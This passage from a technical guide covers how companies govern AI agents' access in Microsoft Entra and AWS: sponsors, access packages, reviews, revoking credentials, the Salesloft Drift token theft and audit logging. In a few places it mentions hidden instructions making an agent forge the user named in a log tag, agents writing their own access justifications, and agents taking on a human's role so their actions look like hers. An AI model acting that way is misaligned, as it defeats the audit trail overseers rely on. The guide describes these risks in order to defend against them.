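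Companies should probably set up the workflow anyway, because the automatic transfer applies only to people who leave. The engineer who moves to marketing hasn't left, so without a workflow she may remain the sponsor of an agent she no longer understands.

The transfer ensures that the agent always has a named sponsor, but it does less to ensure that the sponsor knows what the agent is for. If the engineer's manager also leaves, the agent passes to the manager's manager. After a few years, a director could be the sponsor of several hundred agents whose purpose she would have to guess, and an inventory would still list none of them as orphaned.

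### Reconfirmation, spare sponsors and inactivity

In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that companies could have sponsors or owners review their agents regularly, but that the reviews were manual and more automation would come later. Later that year it added lifecycle policies for agents, which are still in preview. Daily.Entra.News' *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* summarises what the policies let a company do: require someone to reconfirm each agent at intervals, set a minimum number of sponsors and watch for inactivity. The company also sets the notifications, the grace period and what happens to an agent that fails these checks.

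Requiring at least two sponsors for each agent is a simple precaution, because if one resigns, someone who knows the agent remains. Reconfirmation addresses, in principle, the problem of a director who sponsors several hundred agents, because she has to respond for each one.

An administrator can also switch on a ready-made inactivity policy. It notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it a year later, after 455 (Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*). Entra doesn't require an agent to have an owner, so a company should also name fallback recipients for the notices, which the policy allows.

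Inactivity is a poor measure of whether anyone needs an agent. The storage agent runs every Monday, so it will never count as inactive, even if nobody has opened its report since spring. If another agent prepares the accounts archive once a year, on 31 December, the policy will disable it around the end of March, and people will find out when it fails to run the following December.

### Agents outside the scheme

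All of this applies only to agents that have an Entra agent identity. When Semperis examined the preview, Microsoft's overview screen had separate categories for agents with no identity and agents that still used service principals, Entra's older kind of identity for applications. The second category should shrink, because Microsoft began automatically moving agents built in Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for building agents, to the new identities in September 2026, according to Daily.Entra.News.

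An agent can also be covered by the scheme without having an identity of its own. In Microsoft Foundry, a service for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and each gets its own only when someone publishes it. The sponsor of the shared identity therefore answers for whatever unpublished agents the project's developers are experimenting with.

Agents on other platforms, such as AWS's Bedrock or the automation tool n8n, can join through software that Microsoft provides or through federation. But somebody has to connect them, and the storage agent's engineer has no immediate reason to do so while her AWS role works. Her coding assistant is even harder to bring in because it uses her own credentials. The scheme only partly covers even an agent with its own identity when that agent acts for a signed-in user. Entra's Conditional Access rules, which decide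 when to allow a sign-in, treat the request as the user's, so rules aimed at agents don't apply.

Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities throughout a company can push teams towards less transparent kinds of identity. Adding requirements to agent identities probably has the same effect, to a lesser degree. Some engineers will choose a key in a file, which has no such requirements, over an agent identity that needs two sponsors and a quarterly confirmation.

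### One request through an access package

Suppose the company keeps the files of finished projects in Azure and gives the storage agent an Entra identity with the engineer as sponsor. The agent needs permission to delete some of those files. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* advises against having an administrator grant it directly, because a direct grant lasts indefinitely and bypasses approval.

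Instead, the administrator builds an access package. For agents, a package can contain membership of security groups, permissions to call particular applications, and Entra's own administrative roles. It can't contain some other kinds of access, such as site roles in SharePoint Online, so a package designed for employees may not work for agents. Here the administrator creates a group that may delete files in the finished-projects archive and adds membership of that group to the package. She selects "All agents" as the identities that may receive it, so the approver has to keep the wrong agents out.

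The package can have up to three approval stages and an expiry period. The administrator chooses one stage, with the records manager as approver, and a 90-day expiry period.

The engineer then opens Entra's request page, chooses "Requesting for Sponsored agent" and selects the storage agent, following the steps in Microsoft's *Request access package on-behalf-of other identities*. If the company requires a business justification, as Microsoft's *Request access to an access package in entitlement management* describes, she also has to write down why. The completed record might read like this:

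| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Storage agent |
| Requested by | The engineer, as sponsor |
| Reason | Delete working files of the 14 projects that closed before July. Finance has copies of the contracts and invoices. |
| Approved by | The records manager |
| Access begins | 1 September |
| Access ends | 30 November |
| Renewal | The engineer asks and the records manager decides again |

The quality of this record depends mostly on the third row. If the engineer had written "storage optimisation", Entra would have accepted it, and a reviewer in November would have nothing to compare the agent's behaviour with. With the longer version, the records manager can check the list of closed projects and the copies in finance.

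As 30 November approaches, Entra notifies the engineer. She can request an extension if the policy allows one, which can require a new approval, or do nothing and let the access end. Software permissions usually stay until someone remembers to remove them, but this one ends unless it is extended, so useful work can stop because a sponsor is on holiday. A clean-up can wait a fortnight, but a payroll program could not, so a company would want at least two people to receive the notice for it.

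According to Microsoft, the agent can also submit its own request through Entra's programming interface, or an administrator can assign the package directly. Neither route provides quite the same check as a request from the sponsor. If the agent submits the request, its language model may also write the reason, and models are very good at writing plausible reasons. The approver should therefore compare the request with something the agent didn't produce, such as the company's project list. Daily.Entra.News reports that Microsoft has withdrawn a statement implying that direct assignments have an approver, so there may not be one.

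The expiry date also applies only to access the package granted. If the storage agent still has its old access key and AWS execution role, both will work on 1 December as they did before.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Access reviews for software date back to at least June 2021, when Simons announced a preview that let companies review applications with privileged roles (Simons (2021), in *Introducing Azure AD access reviews for service principals*). But someone reviewing software depends much more on the evidence she is given than a manager reviewing an employee's access, who can draw on what she knows of the employee's work and ask the employee questions.

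The storage agent clears a different project bucket each time, so the date it last used each permission is a poor guide to which permissions it should keep, even though that date is the easiest evidence to get.

NHIMG, a publication about non-human identities, says a reviewer who relies on recent use alone can approve access that nobody intended to keep. It recommends also checking the permission's scope, business purpose, named owner and most recently approved use.

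The decision to remove a permission usually depends on what would break, which is harder to find out. The logs can record that the agent reads a folder, but not whether a person acts on the result. A reviewer can trace which other programs call the agent and who receives its report, and ask those people whether they use it. If nobody answers, the only practical test may be to remove the permission for a short time, which is much easier to agree to when someone is standing by to restore it.

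She also needs to know what she is reviewing. NHIMG argues that a review is only a formality unless it covers the agent's identity, the person or program behind it and any related service accounts. For example, the storage agent's Entra identity could pass a careful review while the same agent deletes files in AWS under a role that is on a different list and has a different reviewer.

### Why reviews become routine approval

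If one reviewer is responsible for 150 agents with ten permissions each, she has 1,500 decisions to make. At two minutes each, they would take 50 hours. If she sets aside a four-hour afternoon, she has less than ten seconds for each one, which is only enough time to read a name and click.

The consequences also give her good reason to approve almost everything. If she approves a permission that the agent doesn't need, probably nothing will happen, at least not soon and not in a way that anyone traces to her. If she removes one that it does need, a report fails on Monday and she is on record as having made the decision.

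Microsoft concedes that access reviews are often a "checkbox exercise", in which long lists with little context lead to rubber-stamping. It said this when announcing a product meant to fix the problem, so the statement isn't independent evidence, but it is also unflattering to a company that sells access reviews.

People complain about approval fatigue more than they measure it. They often have in mind numbers like the 93% acceptance rate for one coding agent's permission prompts, which doesn't show fatigue on its own, since perhaps 93% of the requests were fine. That rate also comes from developers approving an agent's next step, which is a different task from reviewing its access once a quarter. To separate fatigue from good judgement, someone would have to insert requests that a reviewer ought to refuse and count how many are approved as the list grows longer. A company could do this with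 little effort in its own reviews by adding a test agent that has an obviously pointless permission.

Microsoft's remedy is an AI agent, the Access Review Agent, which looks at sign-ins, changes among a user's peers and unusual access, then recommends a decision to the reviewer in a chat. For access packages, it also considers the request and approval history, according to Microsoft. That history could help a good deal, because it shows the reviewer why access was originally granted when she is deciding whether it should continue. But she may come to accept the recommendations as automatically as she used to accept the permissions. Microsoft also notes that the agent's recommendations can differ from those on its ordinary review pages, so a reviewer who sees both will have to work out which to follow.

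Giving reviewers fewer decisions seems more promising. Entra now lets them decide on a whole access package as one item, and a refusal removes everything the package granted. For the storage agent, the records manager would then have to judge only whether the clean-up of those 14 projects is finished, which they can do, instead of assessing a list of individual permissions. This works only if the package is narrow. If an administrator has put three unrelated jobs into it, the reviewer must keep access for all three to keep it for one.

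### When one person creates, sponsors and approves

Entra's defaults make it easy for one person to hold several roles. A developer who creates a blueprint becomes its owner, according to Microsoft, and a user who creates an agent without naming a sponsor becomes the sponsor. The engineer could therefore write the storage agent's instructions, hold its credentials, vouch for its purpose and request its access before anyone else has looked at the agent.

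A second person comes in at the approval stage. Daily.Entra.News' *Entitlement Management Request Behalf* (2026) confirms that a request on someone else's behalf still follows the approval steps in the package's policy. But the policy could name the engineer as approver, because she administers the storage. Entra can skip the approval stage for a manager who is both requester and approver, so a company should test whether it does the same for a sponsor. The test should preferably use a package that grants nothing important.

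A team of three can't give every role to a different person. If it can separate only one, it should give the approver's role to someone who is responsible for the data and gains nothing from the agent's success. For the archive, that is the records manager, who can judge whether the company could do without those files even if she doesn't understand language models.

Even when someone other than the owner approves an agent's access, the owner can later change how the agent uses it. Employees' access doesn't have this gap in the same form. The records manager approved an agent that deletes the working files of 14 projects. The next day, the engineer who owns the agent can rewrite its instructions so that it deletes anything older than a year, without triggering another request in Entra. To close this gap, a colleague has to review changes to the agent's instructions, as careful companies already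 do with changes to code.

### Approving a single deletion

A company can also require a person to approve each action that would be hard to undo. In some ways this is easier to do well than an access review, because the approver looks at one action and can picture the result.

An approver who sees only "delete 412 files from the log bucket" knows how many files will go, but not whether they are the right ones. A more useful request would list the largest folders, when someone last opened each, and which files have a copy elsewhere. Ordinary software should prepare this list from the storage records. If the agent writes it, a mistake in the agent's reasoning will carry over into the list, and the approver will have no way to see it.

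A limit on how many files an agent can delete without approval should apply to the month's total. If the agent needs approval only to delete more than 1,000 files at a time, it can delete 900 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday without asking anyone, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit. The approval also has to cover only the exact list that the person saw. Otherwise, the agent could get approval to delete 412 files, find another 60 by the time it starts, and delete them too.

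### Whether agents should be treated like employees

The practical case for comparing agents to employees is that companies already have managers, request forms, review dates and leaving procedures, and people who know how to run them. Microsoft could extend those tools to agents instead of asking every customer to invent something. Nearly every part of the arrangement for employees also has a plausible counterpart for agents, as the archive request shows.

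There are serious objections to governing agents just as a company governs employees, because the arrangement for employees depends on somebody who knows the person. A manager usually chose her employee, or has at least met him, while a sponsor may have inherited an agent because a colleague resigned. A manager can keep track of the work of eight people, but no sponsor can do that for 200 agents. Microsoft itself maintains that governance of agents "must be automated, scalable, and policy-driven", which is hard to reconcile with the arrangement for employees.

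An agent also can't be disciplined. An employee who deletes the wrong archive may lose her job, and knowing this makes her careful. The agent has no wages or reputation to lose. Changing its instructions or removing its permissions may be wise, but these steps fix the agent rather than punish it. The agent doesn't help keep its own record accurate either. An employee complains when she isn't paid and usually reports it if the directory lists her in the wrong department, whereas the storage agent will run for years with a former employee in its sponsor field.

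Defenders of the comparison can reply that it assigns duties to people rather than the agent, much as a company records who signed for a master key. Under this model, one person states a reason for the access, another approves it, a named person checks it later, and the access ends on a set date. All of these people are employees, so the company can hold them to account in the usual way, though legal liability is a separate question.

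This reply is largely right, and it answers the objection about discipline but not the one about the inherited sponsor. If anything, it makes that second objection more pressing, because the arrangement now depends on what the sponsor knows and can do. A sponsor in Entra can stop an agent but can't change its settings. If she thinks the storage agent should delete less, she has to persuade the owner to change it or switch the agent off entirely. A company that blames her for an agent she received last month along with sixty others still had nobody in charge of it.

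The employee model therefore most needs changing at the handover. An employee can explain the job to a new manager, but somebody has to use records to explain an agent's job to its new sponsor, and the company should set a deadline for reading that explanation. Entra's reconfirmation policy could provide the deadline, though clicking "confirm" proves very little about whether the sponsor understands the job. For the storage agent, the company could ask the new sponsor to write two sentences in her own words about what the agent deletes and who would complain if it stopped. If she can't write them within a month, the agent should lose its permission to delete until someone can.

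## Withdrawing access from software

An administrator can withdraw the storage agent's access in several ways. People often call all of them "revoking", but their effects differ, and an administrator who picks the wrong one may believe the agent is shut out while it goes on deleting files.

### Five ways to end access

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a secret (replacing it and disabling the old one) | Anyone who has only the old secret | The identity, its permissions, and sessions that someone opened with the old secret |
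| Letting a token expire | Use of that token after its end time | Everything until then, and the program's ability to get another token |
| Removing a permission | That action, even in sessions already open | All other permissions, and access that a resource's own policy grants |
| Blocking new sessions | Any session the program tries to start from then on | Sessions already open |
| Ending live sessions | Sessions that began before a set time | Later sessions, and long-lived keys |

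AWS customers can cut off a live session with a rule that denies everything. The session's temporary credential stays valid until it expires, but AWS checks permissions at every request, so the rule makes the credential useless. Two AWS pages describe this mechanism in ways that seem contradictory. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* states that customers can.

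For the same reason, removing a permission takes effect in sessions that are already open. If the administrator removes only the permission to delete, the Monday report still arrives. The administrator should remove the line that allows deletion and add an explicit denial, because the log bucket's own policy may also allow deletion.

Rotating a key is the action most likely to make a company wrongly believe it has ended an attacker's access. Netskope, a security company, warns that an attacker who has used a stolen key to obtain temporary credentials can keep using them after the key's owner disables it. Some temporary credentials last up to 36 hours, so a thief who obtains one at 09:59 on Monday may have access until 21:59 on Tuesday, even if an engineer disables the key at 10:00 on Monday.

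### A timeline for the storage agent

Suppose an administrator edits the role's trust policy at 10:00 so that the storage agent can't start new sessions. The agent already has two open.

| Session | With the block alone | If the administrator also denies older sessions at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Started at 09:00, for 12 hours | Works until 21:00 | Stops within minutes |
| Started at 09:55, for 15 minutes | Works until 10:10 | Stops within minutes |

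AWS allows both lengths. Its *Methods to assume a role* states that a role session can last from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between 1 and 12 hours. Lowering that maximum at 10:00 would not shorten the long session, because the change applies only the next time someone takes on the role, according to *Update settings for a role*.

To end the live sessions, the administrator chooses "Revoke active sessions" in the AWS console. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that AWS then attaches a policy to the role. The policy denies every action to sessions that began before that moment or up to about 30 seconds after it. It doesn't affect later sessions, so unless the administrator also blocks new ones, the agent can start another session a minute later and carry on.

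Neither change is instant. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that AWS stores access rules in data centres around the world. An update may take a few minutes to reach them all. If the 10:00 block takes three minutes to spread, the agent might start a 12-hour session at 10:02. The 30-second margin would not cover that session, so it would run until 22:02. The administrator can block that session by choosing "Revoke active sessions" again at, say, 10:10, which moves the cut-off time forward.

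If nobody ends the live sessions, the general rule is:

*exposure = propagation delay + the longest life left on any token once the block has taken effect*

With 15-minute sessions and a three-minute delay, the agent would lose all access by 10:18 without any emergency step. With 12-hour sessions, it could keep access into the evening.

The policy against older sessions covers only temporary credentials, because AWS doesn't record an issue time for any others. The access key that the engineer once stored in GitHub doesn't expire, so the policy wouldn't affect it even if someone attached the policy to the key's own account. Someone has to remember the key and disable it separately.

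### Why teams leave old access alone

Administrators leave old credentials in place for much the same reasons that reviewers approve old permissions. Nobody knows what depends on them, and an outage is more visible than the risk of theft. A trial makes the decision easier, and on AWS an administrator can run one by deactivating an access key without deleting it, then reactivating it within minutes if something fails. The trial has to last as long as the longest gap between uses, which is a week for the storage report, a month for the log clean-up and a year for a program that prepares the annual accounts. A year is too long for anyone to keep watch, so it makes sense to leave the key deactivated, with a note of who deactivated it and why. Some failures are also easy to miss, since a badly written report might omit one of 40 buckets without reporting an error.

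Staged rotation suits a credential that is still in use. AWS lets an IAM user have two access keys at once, so the engineer can create a second key, move the agent to it, and check whether anything else, such as a colleague's script that copied the first key, still uses the old one. Once nothing does, she deactivates the old key and later deletes it. Until she deactivates it, a thief who has the key can use it too, so if the company knows a key has leaked, it should disable the key at once and accept the outage.

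Having no stored secret to rotate is better still. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity, the lowest of which has shared keys that can't be revoked. If such a key leaks, every agent that holds it is exposed until the company replaces it in each one. At the fourth level, agents receive powerful permissions only when they need them and lose them automatically. A company still needs to withdraw access when credentials are short-lived, because a program can keep obtaining new ones as long as it has the role or refresh token behind them.

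### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that the sales software company Salesloft makes for business websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

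*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the attack. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google later found that they had also used tokens for a Drift email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they had also stolen valid tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Amazon's storage service, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Those tokens could have given the attackers access to these services, but much less is known about what they actually opened.

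Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Later accounts often drop the word "potentially".

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company, published one of the most detailed accounts by a victim. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much data could be exported at once. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare then searched the same text and found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

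Several parties could cut off Drift's access, each at a different point. The dates below come from the companies already named, Workday (which makes personnel and finance software), and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

| Who acted | What they cut off | When |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | 20 August |
| Customers' own administrators | Drift's access to their Salesforce systems | Workday after learning of the problem on 23 August; Cloudflare on 25 August |
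| Salesforce | The connection to Drift, then to all Salesloft products | 27 and 28 August |
| Google | The email feature's tokens for Google Workspace | 28 August |
| Each customer, at each outside service | API keys the customer had given to Drift | No common date |

The Salesforce tokens worked for 12 days after the first known theft, and Cloudflare's data was stolen three days before Salesloft revoked them. Google acted on the email tokens 19 days after their first known misuse. Revocation itself took very little of this time, since Salesloft announced the problem and the revocation on the same day. Before that, the attackers kept their access because nobody had noticed them.

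In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security pointed out. Cloudflare had no indication that the notice concerned it until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it three days later. Mandiant, the incident response firm Salesloft hired, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who reconnected promptly may have put new tokens into a system the attackers could still reach.

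Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the passwords and keys in the copied data. In autumn 2025, attackers broke into Gainsight, another company whose software connects to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* links that attack to secrets from the Drift theft. Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens as well. A critic quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, objected that Salesforce had deleted the tokens along with the records customers needed to find out which of their users had granted access. Disabling a token while keeping its record would avoid this problem.

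The cut-off also disrupted customers' work. On 28 August, Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product along with Drift, although Salesloft said it had no evidence of malicious activity in the main product. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) shows that the connection stayed down until 7 September. Customers could still send emails and make calls through Salesloft, but the results didn't reach Salesforce, and changes in one system didn't appear in the other. They then had to reconcile the two sets of records before they could switch the connection back on. Mandiant eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the main product. Salesforce could not have known that on 28 August, and it was reasonable to disconnect the rest of a supplier's systems when an intruder had got into one part of them.

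Attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on the identity company Okta, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits a setting that made its Salesforce system refuse connections from unfamiliar network addresses. Okta sells identity products and so has an interest in this account, but Salesforce offers the setting to its customers. Unlike revocation, the setting worked while the token was still valid and before anyone knew of the theft. Okta adds that many online services don't offer such a restriction.

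### Sub-agents, stored tokens and queued work

Drift kept hundreds of customers' tokens in one place, and an AI agent with many connections can do the same on a smaller scale. South argues that a company that retires an agent, or suspects that someone has compromised it, should remove the agent's identity from every connected system rather than only revoke its current credentials.

The storage agent might have delegated work that is still under way at 10:00. For example, it might have asked the clean-up agent at 09:50 to deal with two finished projects, and the clean-up agent might then have started a one-hour session under its own role. The policy that ends the storage agent's older sessions applies only to credentials from the storage agent's role, so the clean-up agent can continue until 10:50. Before then, it can use its session to start another under a third role. AWS limits each session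 started this way to an hour, but a chain of them can last longer.

AWS lets a company stop the whole chain of sessions if it has prepared for this. Whoever starts the first session can attach a "source identity" to it, such as the storage agent's name. Nobody can change this value afterwards, and it carries over when one role takes on another. A single rule can then deny every request that carries the name without affecting other users of the same roles. AWS also describes using organisation-wide limits to apply such denials across accounts. The session's ordinary name is less dependable because it can change at each step. If nobody set a source identity at the start, the administrator has to find and end each session separately.

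Blocking the agent's AWS role doesn't cancel its tokens for outside services. If it holds a token for another company's archive, that company will accept the token until it expires or someone there revokes it. Before the emergency, the engineer needs a list of every service the agent has connected to. She should also search the agent's saved notes and past conversations for secrets, as Cloudflare had to search its support cases.

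Queued work is easy to overlook because another program may carry it out. Suppose an agent queues 412 deletions at 09:30, and a separate program with its own permissions processes the queue at 14:00. Withdrawing the agent's access at 10:00 does not stop those deletions. To prevent them, either the program has to check again, just before each deletion, that the agent still has the authority to request it, or someone has to pause the queue manually.

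An agent can also leave standing instructions behind. Cloud storage services let customers set a rule that deletes files after a certain age, and if the storage agent created one in March, the provider will keep applying it after the agent is removed. Schedules and identities the agent created can also remain active. An administrator who wants to end the agent's influence has to review what it changed as well as what it can still do.

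### Revocation signals between providers

Companies could find stolen tokens faster if their suppliers told one another about them. The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, is a standard way for one service to notify others of a security event, such as a compromised account. Okta wants a common baseline for business software to include both the framework and a standard method of revoking tokens. Okta argues that with both in place, the services connected to Drift could have cut off a compromised token at once.

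This is too optimistic about the Drift case as a whole, because nobody knew of the theft between 8 and 20 August, so no signal could have gone out. But signals could have helped a good deal afterwards. Cloudflare would have had an alert on 20 August instead of 23 August. Google would not have needed another eight days to deal with the email tokens if Salesloft had reported everything the attackers could reach, but at the time Salesloft thought that only customers with the Salesforce connection were affected.

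The service that receives a signal still has to decide what to do. Disconnecting an agent automatically is faster than waiting for a person to confirm, but a false alarm from one supplier could then stop work at thousands of companies. A reasonable compromise might be to suspend the token immediately but keep the connection's settings, so that restoring it takes minutes. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also asks suppliers to give customers direct access to their security logs, which a customer could use to check an alert.

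### Emergency cut-offs

An emergency cut-off stops an agent before anyone has traced all its credentials. Delta Air Lines has built one into the gateway through which its agents receive traffic. Chief architect Brittany Doncaster described it at AWS's re:Invent conference in 2026, according to MarketBeat. Delta scores its agents, and if an agent's scores cross a threshold, the gateway can block traffic to it within seconds. Humans still supervise the agents.

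The gateway can block requests without a list of existing tokens, and it does so within seconds, while an AWS policy change may take a few minutes. But it can only block what passes through it. An agent that already has its instructions, and credentials that work directly with a storage service, could carry on, and so could its sub-agents. The company should therefore use the gateway to gain time and then withdraw the credentials as usual.

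The cut-off also depends on the scores falling soon enough and for the right reasons. MarketBeat's report doesn't include the threshold or how often the gateway has blocked an agent, so it is hard to judge how well the cut-off works in practice. A cut-off that reacts to bad results would probably have come too late for the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but it could stop an agent that is working through 40 buckets.

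People also need a way to use the cut-off. AWS provides one for cases where outside suppliers have temporary access to a customer's account. The access ends automatically after an agreed period, but according to AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access*, either the person who requested it or an administrator can end it early. Giving both of them this power is sensible because the person who notices a problem often isn't an administrator.

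### Stopping an agent halfway

The main objection to cutting off access suddenly is that it can leave systems half-changed. The storage agent might be moving a project to the archive when it loses access. If it has deleted 200 of the 412 originals but hasn't updated the index, staff will look for files that seem to be missing. AWS warns that ending a role's sessions can make users lose unsaved work. Salesloft's customers had to reconcile their records even though the cut-off only interrupted an exchange of data.

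This is a real drawback, but programs also stop halfway when a machine crashes, a network fails or a token expires, so an agent that can't be interrupted safely is already a problem. The engineer can have the storage agent copy each file, check the copy, update the index and only then delete the original. If it stops at any point, the worst result is a duplicate. Databases can often group changes so that either all take effect or none do. MarketBeat reports that AWS is previewing separate branches of a production database where agents can test changes. An agent cut off while working in a branch leaves the live data unchanged, though somebody still has to apply the finished changes later.

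The company can also choose how abruptly to stop an agent. If the company is retiring the agent, or the sponsor has left, it can block new tasks and let the agent finish the current one. If it suspects an attack, it should cut the agent off immediately, because each further step may do more damage than leaving the task unfinished.

These measures work less well for actions in other companies' systems. If an agent has paid the first of two linked invoices or emailed half the customers on a list, it can't undo those actions, and once it loses access it can't finish the job either. Someone else has to finish it, and that person needs permission to do so and a record of each step the agent completed. The record must remain available after the agent loses access.

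## Audit logs that tell an agent's actions from a person's

Suppose a colleague finds a server log missing from the log bucket and wants to know which agent deleted it, for whom, on whose authority and why. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep records of what their agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). How much those records help her depends on choices the company made before the deletion.

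### The deletion under the engineer's role

If the storage agent used the engineer's credentials, AWS's entry for the deletion would look roughly like this (shortened):

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-03T15:04:10Z",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "assumed-role/StorageAdmin/engineer"
  },
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "company-logs",
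    "key": "2025/03/server-12.log"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.24",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli"
}
```

The entry establishes what happened and when, but little else.

| Question | What the entry shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | A session of the engineer's role sent the request with AWS's command-line tool | Whether she typed the command or an agent ran it, and which agent |
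| For whom? | The engineer's name | Whether a colleague had asked the agent to do it |
| On whose authority? | The role AWS checked | Whether anyone approved this deletion |
| Why? | Nothing | The instruction, and anything the agent had read |

The network address doesn't distinguish an agent from an employee if the agent runs on her laptop. Speed is a weak clue, because she couldn't have typed 412 deletions one by one in nine seconds but could have run an ordinary script that made them.

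A company can also make the mistake of logging an agent's action without identifying the person who requested it. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to list storage buckets. The log records the request only under a name like "agentcore-bot".

### The same deletion with markers

Now suppose the agent has its own role, and its software starts a separate session for each task. It gives the session a name and attaches session tags, which are labels that last as long as the session. The agent then reaches storage through an MCP server that AWS runs. The deletion leaves two useful entries, adapted here from samples that AWS published. AWS recorded the first when the session began:

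```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-03T15:01:40Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "role/agent-role-storage",
    "roleSessionName": "storage-task-7f3a",
    "principalTags": {
      "AccessType": "AI",
      "OnBehalfOf": "engineer"
    }
  }
}
```

The second is the deletion itself:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-12-03T15:04:10Z",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
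    "arn": "assumed-role/agent-role-storage/storage-task-7f3a",
    "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
  },
  "eventName": "DeleteObject",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "company-logs",
    "key": "2025/03/server-12.log"
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
  "userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
}
```

The colleague can read the agent's role and the session name in the second entry, then search for that session name to find the first entry, which holds the tags. This works only if each task has its own session name.

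AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that tags appear mainly in log entries for administrative requests. It therefore recommends searching by role name first, and naming every agent's role in a fixed pattern, such as `agent-role-storage`. It also recommends an organisation-wide rule that stops agents from taking on roles meant for people. Without that rule, an agent could switch to an engineer's role, and its next deletion would look like hers in the log.

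The `invokedBy` field identifies the MCP server, not the agent. If the engineer's coding assistant used her role through that server, the colleague could tell the assistant's requests from commands the engineer had typed, but not whether the assistant was Kiro or Claude Code. The server's name replaces the network address in the log entry, so the entry doesn't show where the request started. These markers appear only on requests that go through the server, so limits on the underlying role still matter.

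### Who fills in each field

| Field | Who sets it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Time, action and file | AWS | Little, if the log is intact |
| Role | AWS, from the credential | Several programs may share the role, or a thief may have the credential |
| `invokedBy`, for AWS's own MCP servers | AWS | It shows the path and not who made the decision |
| Session name and tags | The program that starts the session | The program can enter anything the role's trust policy accepts |
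| `userAgent`, on ordinary requests | The program that sends the request | The program can imitate another |

Requests made through AWS's managed MCP servers carry context keys, which show that the request came through such a server and which one. A policy can use these keys to block deletions made through those servers. AWS says callers can't forge the keys because AWS adds them inside its own service. If the company runs its own MCP server, that server has to set session tags instead, and the company has to trust that nobody has altered the server's code.

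Labels set by the caller are good enough for finding ordinary mistakes, because a program that misreads an instruction usually still gives its own name correctly. They are much weaker evidence after an attack. If the language model can choose the `OnBehalfOf` tag, an instruction hidden in a document could make it enter the finance director's name. Conventional software should instead copy the name from a verified token that identifies both the user and the agent. An administrator can also make the role's trust policy reject sessions without the expected tags, but AWS can't check whether the person named in the tag asked for the work.

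In any case, the colleague needs more than the deletion's log entry to establish that it was authorized. The entry shows that AWS allowed the deletion, but the policy may have changed since then. The colleague has to use earlier entries for policy changes to reconstruct the role's permissions at 15:04, then look for a request or approval that covers the task.

### Actions missing from the log

An investigator may find no log entry for a deleted file. By default, AWS's audit log records management events, such as creating a bucket or changing a role, but not data events, such as reading or deleting a file. Customers can turn on logging for data events, but this won't add a record of an earlier deletion.

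AWS says that requests passed on by its managed MCP servers count as data events. Taken literally, this could include an agent's change to an access rule, so the default log might omit that change even though it would record the same one made directly by a person. A company that relies on the default log should test this by having an agent make a harmless change.

AWS also advises customers to log data events for the memory, gateway and runtime of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A company that logs only its storage could see that a file was deleted but not which tool the agent called beforehand.

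AWS charges by the number of data events logged, so other traffic to the same buckets can cost far more to log than the storage agent's. Suppose the agent opens 5 million files a week, or 260 million a year. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per 100,000 events, logging them would cost $260 a year. If a website also fetches pictures from those buckets a billion times a day, logging its requests would cost $1,000 a day, plus the cost of storing and searching the entries.

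Customers can use selectors to limit which events they log. The company might record deletions everywhere but reads only in sensitive buckets, such as payroll. This is a sensible way to save money, but if someone tricks the agent into copying a file from a bucket where reads aren't logged, the original stays in place and no entry shows that the agent opened it.

### Joining the records of several agents

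The colleague's search gets harder when the storage agent hands work to other agents. For example, a request to clear a finished project's bucket might again go through the clean-up agent and the checking agent, each with its own role and log.

AWS distinguishes two cases. If one agent directly takes on another's role, the new session's name can include the first agent's identifier, which makes the link visible in AWS's log. If the agents exchange messages through AgentCore, each runs in an independent session and the roles don't form a chain. The company then needs a correlation identifier, a label that every agent passes on with the task and writes in its records. The joined records might look like this:

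| Time | Source | What it records | Identifier |
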